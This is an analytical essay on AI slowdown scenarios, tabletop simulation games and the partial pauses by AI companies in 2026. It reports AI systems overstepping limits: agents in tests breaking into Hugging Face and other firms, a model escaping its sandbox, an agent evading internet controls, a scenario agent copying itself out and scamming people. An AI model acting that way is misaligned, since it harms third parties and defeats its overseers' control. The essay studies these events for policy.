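Rules can slow AI piecemeal too. In Big AI, people use open models to make deepfakes of the American president, and the White House restricts the release of the most powerful ones. In one ending, the European Union responds to the American restrictions with steeper penalties and surprise audits. Officials have a separate reason for each measure, and nobody proposes to slow frontier research. Regulatory uncertainty still slows the growth of models around 2027, according to the notes to the projections.

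The slowdown is slight, especially for the leading American companies. The American limit applies to open models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while in one ending the leading companies expect to use over 10^28 for closed models by the end of 2027. Accumulating rules may therefore slow smaller rivals and public releases more than frontier training.

Small concessions can also turn a slowdown back into a race. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by scamming people and emptying their cryptocurrency accounts. The American president asks companies to pause new deployments, and governments hold a summit, but work on more capable models has resumed by mid-2028. In February 2029 a company called EthosAI announces that it can't make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments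 to ban such models, including those that companies use only internally.

The two leaders settle for stopping companies from releasing more capable models. They let internal development continue because neither will risk falling behind and inspectors can't yet verify a complete halt.

In the "Unstable pause" ending, the agreement makes safety harder to achieve. Outside scientists can't study the unreleased models, while AI speeds up research inside the companies. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new president to reconsider. After weeks of consultation, the president approves a twelve-month pilot, in which a limited number of AI researchers work on approved scientific projects in isolated, monitored data centres. China follows within days. Both governments call the pilots confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race.

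The president approved only a limited trial, and refusing it would not have stopped the research already under way. To stop that research, the two leaders would have had to accept EthosAI's proposal more than two years earlier. A reader could still reasonably call the approval a fork, since one person gave it and could have refused. In the hopeful ending, the leaders sign the same weak deal, and researchers then happen to find a reliable way to detect deception by AI.

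### Two opposed accounts of gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world slowly because institutions adopt technology slowly. They argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a better model has little effect until companies build products on it and other organisations rearrange their work around those products. Regulation, cost and practical difficulties can delay each step. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces their focus on adoption to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that they also compare AI to coal mining and meatpacking, which went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up. On this view, society controls AI through many ordinary rules and purchasing decisions, and a dramatic choice between racing and stopping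 may never arise.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main disagreement is whether AI will begin to improve itself rapidly within the next two to ten years. If it does, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection, because the companies that build AI can immediately use it for their own research. British figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary businesses are adopting AI slowly. Only about one firm in four uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. But these figures are weak evidence about AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

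In the "gradual disempowerment" argument, change also comes through small steps, but it ends badly. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named the argument in a 2025 paper, where they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces people in these roles, human influence weakens, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Transformation Economy includes a version of this process. Its AI systems are generally safe and people keep the final say on major decisions, but they overrule AI less and less. Take-off offers a reason, since most of its managers have learned by 2030 that the AI is nearly always right, so each approval makes sense on its own. In that world's better ending, humanity chooses to slow down in 2032 to decide what future it wants. By then AI systems run most of the economy and help guide the discussion,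 so it is hard to tell how much of the choice is still human.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account relies on institutions being reluctant to hand over control, while Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to weaken that reluctance. The UK's AI Security Institute found some early evidence of delegation in a study of more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools. New interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets or trade instead of only reading data. This shows what developers have made possible, but it doesn't show how often firms let AI act unchecked.

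The two sides in the debate over normal technology have also looked for common ground. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, wrote jointly with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the AI 2027 team. An AI-generated abstract of the article by Kapoor and his co-authors lists several points of agreement:

- Alignment remains unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone.
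- AI should not control critical systems autonomously.
- Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits.
- Governments should be able to track the technology and prevent unmonitored self-improvement.
- Useful AI should spread through the economy.

According to the abstract, both sides also expect AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. That would be a large concession from the AI 2027 team, and the abstract may overstate it. The policy points are more useful here because a government could adopt all of them without knowing whether a fork is coming, and doing so would make its officials more likely to notice one if it came.

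### What officials can do with such a set

A set without a fork suits officials who have to plan for conditions they don't control. The UK government left its own future policies out of the scenarios so that departments could test a proposal against each scenario and see where it fails. A hospital trust, for example, could ask whether a contract with an American AI supplier would still make sense if the United States restricted access, without needing to know who imposed the restriction or why.

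The design is much less helpful to someone who wants to change the pace or direction of AI. Suppose a minister prefers Augmented Growth to Transformation Economy. The narrative describes how earlier accidents and misuse bring countries together, but it doesn't identify which government made the first proposal, what that government gave up, or when the opportunity would have passed.

The government's guidance suggests filling this gap by backcasting from a preferred future, which in effect asks users to write the missing decisions themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it instead assumed advanced AI and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. That is reasonable for a department that has to run a health service, but if other departments do the same, there may be nobody asking whether Britain could influence the pace of progress.

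## The scenario sets side by side, and what players do in simulation games

In March 2025 about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing how advanced AI might threaten national security. As in the British and OECD scenarios, nobody in the scenarios they discussed chooses between racing and slowing down. These sets and one from RAND allow a rough comparison of where different writers place the fork. The writers make the characters' choices in all of them, while simulation games give some evidence of what people do when they choose for themselves.

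### The Canadian and RAND scenarios

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the Ottawa workshop with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) combine three uncertainties: how fast AI's abilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. From the 30 resulting combinations, they choose five worlds for 2030.

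In AI Stall, the technology barely improves after 2026 but spreads widely. In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many computer tasks but stalls before reaching AGI. The other three worlds contain superintelligence. In Hypercompetition, several developers each control one, in Hyperpower, a single developer controls the only superintelligence, and in Rogue ASI, nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota excluded worlds in which AI has only just reached human level by 2030, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. *AI 2027* places its fork at roughly that stage, so their selection leaves out the period when a choice would be most urgent.

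A deliberate slowdown appears only in two footnotes to Precarious Precipice. In this variant, governments decide that AGI is too dangerous and jointly ban it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the result could be prosperous and much less precarious than a natural plateau, though hard to maintain. Yet one of their main recommendations is that nobody develop AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The scenarios don't describe who would impose such a ban or what would persuade them. One workshop participant in effect asked for a trigger, with objective milestones and measures that would follow when AI reached them.

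Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe RAND's eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. RAND's newsletter introducing it, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), is about how AGI might change geopolitics if it emerges. That framing makes the arrival of AGI a starting condition, although governments may still face choices within each scenario.

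Other work at RAND also treats the pace of AI as something to prepare for. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to limit its speed, so it doesn't depend on a choice between the two.

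Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, a scenario set from outside government and security research, presents two futures that its contributors consider desirable and realistic. In one, called Tool AI, people build powerful, controllable systems without pursuing too much general or independent intelligence. This restraint is part of the scenario from the start. The other future relies on decentralised and defensive technology.

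### Eleven sets and five questions

The table shows the answers to the five questions for these sets and those from earlier sections. A dash means that the question doesn't arise or has no known answer.

| Set | Kind of author | Decider | Trigger | When | What must still go right | Reversible? | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecasters | Committee of company leaders and officials | Leaked memo | October 2027, when AI surpasses human researchers | Proof of deception, a safer model, no war | Yes, racing resumes within months | – |
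| Veld's sequel | Forecasters | US president, later several governments | Leaked memo, then a drone strike and nuclear threats | October to December 2027 | Treaty holds | Shutdown yes, Agent-4's escape no | Collapse of the treaty "just as plausible" |
| *AI 2040* | Forecasters recommending a plan | US president, with China | Public alarms and an election | 2029, before AI automates coding | Inspection, safety research, a deal lasting about a decade | Yes, at the cost of the newest chips | 3–15% for Plan A |
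| MIRI's proposals | Advocacy group | Governments | – | Once an Off Switch exists | Worldwide enforcement | Yes, once developers can build safely | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | Advocacy group | Governments | None needed | Immediately | Institutions that sustain a 20-year ban | – | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | Think tank | Nobody | – | Worlds part by early 2026 | Depends on the ending | In Plateau, if investment returns | – |
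| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government | Nobody | – | Worlds differ from 2028 | – | – | – |
| OECD trajectories | Intergovernmental body | Nobody | – | Pace differs by 2030 | – | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Think tank | Nobody | – | Worlds differ by 2030 | International cooperation in most worlds | – | – |
| Pavel and colleagues | Think tank | – | – | After AGI emerges | – | – | – |
| Foresight Institute | Advocacy group | – | – | From the start | – | – | – |

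Most cells are empty for the sets that start from conditions, because the questions apply only when somebody makes a choice. Few of the sets give odds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that planners can do without them, because even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. But someone deciding whether to slow down needs an estimate of how likely disaster is, because the case for giving up a lead depends on it.

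A plausible hypothesis is that authors put the fork where they have the most experience or influence. If so, forecasters, some of whom have worked at AI companies, would put it inside a leading company. Think tanks and government bodies would put it in the starting conditions, and advocacy groups would put it in state action.

Eight of the eleven sets fit this pattern. All five from think tanks and public bodies start from conditions, and two of the three from advocacy groups depend on governments. The third advocacy set, from the Foresight Institute, is an exception. So are two of the three sets by forecasters, in which the American president makes the choice. The third, *AI 2027*, fits only loosely because its committee includes government employees.

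Eight out of eleven is a weaker result than it sounds, because the sets come from only nine organisations, and all three of the forecasters' sets come from the AI Futures Project. The public bodies and think tanks are also not independent of one another. The British and OECD sets share an adviser with the one from the Centre for Future Generations. Cass-Beggs was previously the OECD's head of strategic foresight, and his report cites both the OECD's and the Centre's sets as examples. Their agreement may reflect a shared method more than anything about think tanks. Some of the labels are also debatable, since MIRI does research and the Foresight Institute doesn't campaign for a halt.

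### Whether purpose explains more

The AI Futures Project allows a better comparison, because largely the same people wrote one set of scenarios to predict and another to recommend, so the kind of organisation can't explain the difference between them. Its blog post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) calls *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and announces a prescriptive scenario about how the US government should act. In *AI 2027*, a company committee chooses between racing and slowing down. The prescriptive scenario gives that choice to a president and places it at an earlier stage of AI development.

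Across the whole table, purpose explains the fork's location only slightly better. Nine sets, instead of eight, fit the rule that predictions put the fork in a company, attempts to persuade put it in state action, and planning aids put it in starting conditions. Veld's sequel is still an exception, because it is a prediction that gives the decision to the president. It does so because its race between companies is closer, so the writer's view of how far ahead the leading company is can matter as much as the purpose.

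Several of these writers use scenarios for stress-testing, which can lead to opposite designs. The British scenarios leave out government policy, whereas *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing the proposed policy into the story. It argues that many AI policies run into difficulties as soon as someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which those policies make the world better. The writer also has to explain why anyone would adopt the policy and how others would react.

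This kind of test would help assess Cass-Beggs and da Mota's recommended ban on AGI. In their Rogue ASI world, more reckless competitors overtake the cautious companies. That is an argument against leaving restraint to individual companies, but the scenario set doesn't address whether governments would do better.

The design of a scenario set may depend most on whether the writer expects readers to make the choice between racing and slowing down, or to live with its results. The Centre for Future Generations says its scenarios should help policymakers with today's decisions, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* aims to help decision-makers anticipate and prepare. Both address people with some power over the pace of AI, yet mostly ask them to plan around it. This explanation is hard to test with eleven sets, partly because it is tempting to infer a writer's purpose from the design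 it is supposed to explain.

### Intelligence Rising: nobody waited at the end

In simulation games, players make the choices that scenario writers make for their characters. The largest published body of evidence on AI races comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers began developing in 2018. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses its policies and research spending without seeing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides what happens. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

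*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

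In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a delay to the team about to deploy the most advanced AI, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. If the games were independent trials, zero in 43 would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 7%. The games weren't fully independent, because the same three people facilitated all of them and shared their experience.

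The result is more striking because the players were self-selected, and many already knew about AI risk. The company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but in private they often neglected it until the end. The players seem to have understood the danger but were unwilling to give up a win.

The rules also encouraged this. Teams had victory conditions, and several often reached the final technology together on the last turn. A team that waited then could lose, with no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. A real company expects to exist next year, and its executives would face the consequences of a disaster. The games are therefore better evidence of how companies would act in a close race than of how a company with a comfortable lead would act.

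Players did sometimes pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often led to better outcomes because it left time to check that the systems were safe. They don't count these pauses, and they concede that such caution may be less realistic. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, sometimes only from the middle of the game, but this didn't guarantee a good ending.

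In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder when players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Hurried deals near the end also tended to break down. Agreements had the best chance of holding when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on rigorous inspections. Even when everyone complied, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

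Domestic politics undid some of the progress. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often broke with earlier agreements. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then lost interest.

Other slowdowns came from conflict rather than caution. China sometimes blockaded Taiwan or seized its chip factories, which slowed AI research without stopping it and made the countries trust each other less. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to keep the leader from finishing, so a leader that refuses to slow down may be forced to.

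These results favour *AI 2040*'s early agreement with inspections over a last-minute decision by one company. They don't directly test the vote in *AI 2027*, which is about internal use of a research system rather than final deployment. A RAND model without human players gives a broadly similar result. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the technology's spread. In the games, players who knew about such risks still cheated, so awareness may help only when inspection makes cheating difficult.

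Some of the other findings come partly from the game's design. Its creators made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, and companies pull ahead unless governments act in advance. This partly explains why Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments reacted too slowly. The facilitators also made it harder for the American team than for the Chinese team to nationalise a company. The Chinese team usually behaved more consistently on safety, but the players were mostly American or European, so this shows how they imagine Chinese leaders.

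The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and detailed forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers introduced new policy options in 2023, and the analysis excludes the games that used them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar four-team game, now with companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Sessions take four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher says much shorter versions don't work. Players still have only minutes for decisions that would take a real government months, which leaves little time to build the trust that the best outcomes required.

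### Exercises that start late or in a crisis

The AI Futures Project has run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. It takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few have escalated to a world war. The project gives no count of runs in which players slowed down.

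The starting position makes a slowdown difficult. Play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. By the time the United States could first pause, its lead would already be small. In *AI 2040*, the two governments reach their agreement before AI automates coding, so an exercise that begins later can't show whether players would have agreed that early. The AI Futures Project starts play in April 2027 because it considers major government intervention unlikely before then. It also used these exercises to write *AI 2027*, so they aren't an independent check on that story.

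A player who took part in two altered versions describes how much the assigned roles can matter. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. That pause depended heavily on the role the organisers gave the American president. In the other version, China had those qualities but less leverage over the other players, and the AI systems won just as easily. In another exercise, players in the role of misaligned AI systems caused the slowdown by refusing to build more powerful successors, because they didn't expect to be able to control them. These anecdotes can't show how often either outcome occurs.

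In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, a simulated committee of the president's senior national security advisers faces a version of the choice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential*. Each scenario is both an acute crisis and a sign that transformative AI is approaching, and the players work out what the events mean for the United States. According to another RAND report in the series, which covers four runs of a single scenario, the committee discusses courses of action presented by its staff and recommends one to the president.

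This makes the exercises useful for studying how officials respond once a warning has reached them, but the organisers have already supplied the warning and gathered the right people to hear it. They also supply the first list of options, which could make a slowdown look more or less practical before anyone speaks. The committee only advises, so even if it unanimously recommended slowing down, a president who may not be in the game would still make the decision.

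## The partial pauses of 2026 as a test

In the simulation games, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI agreed to wait. But between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies leading AI development, repeatedly stopped or delayed parts of their work. None of these steps ended the race, and some lasted only weeks. They are still a useful check on the scenarios, because they were made by executives with real competitors.

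### A dropped pledge and a summer of break-ins

The year's first change was a move away from pausing. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time.

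In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly worked for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He now thought these were not enough and wanted governments to do more. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had shown how AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

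In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

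Other companies then found similar problems, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test that Meta said was misconfigured. In September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

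Employees were also pressing for a slowdown. In July, 1,134 staff signed the public "Pacing the Frontier" letter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The letter led the AI Futures Project to draft its proposals for regulating American companies first.

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers run systems they don't yet trust. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* describes a narrower, two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it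 began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

Anthropic's summer halts were narrow too. On 31 August it reported, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The next day it released an updated version of its Fable model. Both companies stopped the work closest to the harm they had seen and continued most of the rest, as governments did when they banned only the nuclear tests that caused fallout.

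### September: a call to slow down and a wider pause

By September some executives were discussing the pace of the whole field. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

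On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

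He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

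Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of advanced AI from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

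Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

OpenAI's widest pause came two weeks after Amodei's essay, but it followed another incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards.

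On 28 September the press reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision itself covered only the release. According to KTVU, the company's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. In internal tests it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### Washington, Beijing and Google

Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up Amodei's call. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

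On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits it with promoting steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such steps could make a later slowdown easier to check, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

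Diplomacy achieved about as much. After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel might help contain an accident, but neither country agreed to slow down or admit inspectors, whereas both do in *AI 2040*.

Chinese state media were also suspicious of the essay. Alberto quotes the *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while American companies slow down. To Beijing, that looks more like a way for the United States to keep its lead while slowing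 down than like a mutual slowdown.

Google kept releasing models, announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, five days after OpenAI's pause became public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a news aggregation site, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis's support for pacing therefore had no visible effect on his company's schedule.

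### The announcements of 30 November

Two months after OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic delayed a training run that had not yet started. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining of the company's next model would begin in January at the earliest instead of in November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

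Amodei insisted that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

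Other research continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei concedes in a note that smaller experiments inside Anthropic will make up for some but not all of the lost time.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable. As a third step, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it internally for research that makes future models more capable.

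Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass a law built on five principles. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The government could block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

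Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

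OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that falls steadily as models improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed the measure a week earlier, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at planning.

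Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their plan also relies on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Companies would struggle to agree on limits without answering these questions, and a rival could reasonably refuse to sign until they were answered.

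### Waiting periods as repeated gates

The 14-day wait differs from the other steps because it repeats with every new frontier model, whereas a vote like the one in *AI 2027* happens once. Each time, the company trains a model, holds it back from capability research, studies it, and then decides whether to let it help build the next one. Amodei's proposed law would initially set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

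Each gate delays research by less than the full wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model triples the speed of research and the new one quadruples it. During a 14-day wait, the company does research that would take humans 42 days without a model, but with the new model it could have done 56 days' worth. The new model makes up the difference in three and a half days, so that is the delay. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, the same wait would delay research by more than twelve days. The gate therefore slows research most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when people most need time to study it.

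Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of these delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

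These are medians of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland calls this assumption generous. The proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could try to improve their models in steps too small to count. The agency would have to decide when a change amounts to a new model, and the companies would have a stake in its decision.

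Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a deal with China, such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison is fair about the size of the first step but less fair to the design, since a regulator already running a 14-day gate could extend it to 90 days much more quickly than a legislature could create one during an emergency.

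### The steps compared

The table includes the two proposals because they would change who decides.

| Step | Decider | Trigger | Scope | Length | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Anthropic | Competition | Slows nothing; frees future training | – | Anthropic can restore the pledge |
| August: OpenAI pauses training | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and sandbox escape | Some reinforcement learning; largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Training resumed |
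| Summer: Anthropic's halts | Anthropic | Followed break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | At Anthropic's discretion |
| Late September: OpenAI's wider pause | OpenAI | Agent's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No fixed end | Once OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | Internal safety tests | Release | No fixed end | OpenAI can release the model |
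| 30 November: pretraining delay | Anthropic | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | Training begins in January or later |
| 30 November: release pause | Anthropic | Inadequate detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Once detection improves |
| 30 November: 14-day wait | Anthropic | Each new frontier model | Internal use for capability research | 14 days per model | Anthropic can end the experiment |
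| Proposed: 60–90-day wait | Congress, then an agency | Each significantly more capable model | The same use, at all frontier companies | 60–90 days per model, extendable | New legislation |
| Proposed: OpenAI's limits | AI companies jointly | Each capability threshold | Development beyond the threshold | Until safeguards are adequate | Limits loosen over time |

Companies made all the decisions that took effect, and each company could reverse its own. Governments appear only in Amodei's proposal for a law.

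The August and September stops followed an incident or a worrying test result at the company that stopped. The November pretraining delay did not, so it is closer to the biologists' pause of 1974, in which researchers held back before an accident. But in September Amodei had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down and urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. If Anthropic followed that advice, the delay resembles the earlier stops more closely, because an incident at a rival contributed to it even though nothing had gone wrong with the new model.

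### Which mechanism fits

Warning events explain the individual stops well. A company can stop its own training run without persuading a legislature, so OpenAI could respond to the September escape within days. Its engineers had direct evidence, and the company would have found it hard to blame anyone else.

The same events did much less to slow other companies. Google's autumn releases went ahead even though its model had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic released new models while OpenAI's most capable ones were restricted. This fits the American hospital case in Veld's story, where one company withdraws a product and another pulls ahead.

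The partial pauses of 2026 resemble a deal least. The companies agreed publicly that the frontier needed pacing but did not agree on a limit, and Washington and Beijing agreed only to talk. The lack of a deal matters because a company that holds back alone cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same, and OpenAI complained that it paused "at a real competitive cost". Embedded evaluators could eventually supply that information, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far given them less than full employee-like access, to protect their trade secrets.

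No single decision in 2026 determined whether companies would race or slow down. OpenAI's September pause was the most sweeping and would make a convincing fork in a scenario, but the company announced it as temporary, and Google announced a new frontier model within a week. Anthropic's record is even harder to reduce to one choice. In February it gave up its pledge to pause, in the summer it halted some tests, in September it released models, and in November it delayed pretraining.

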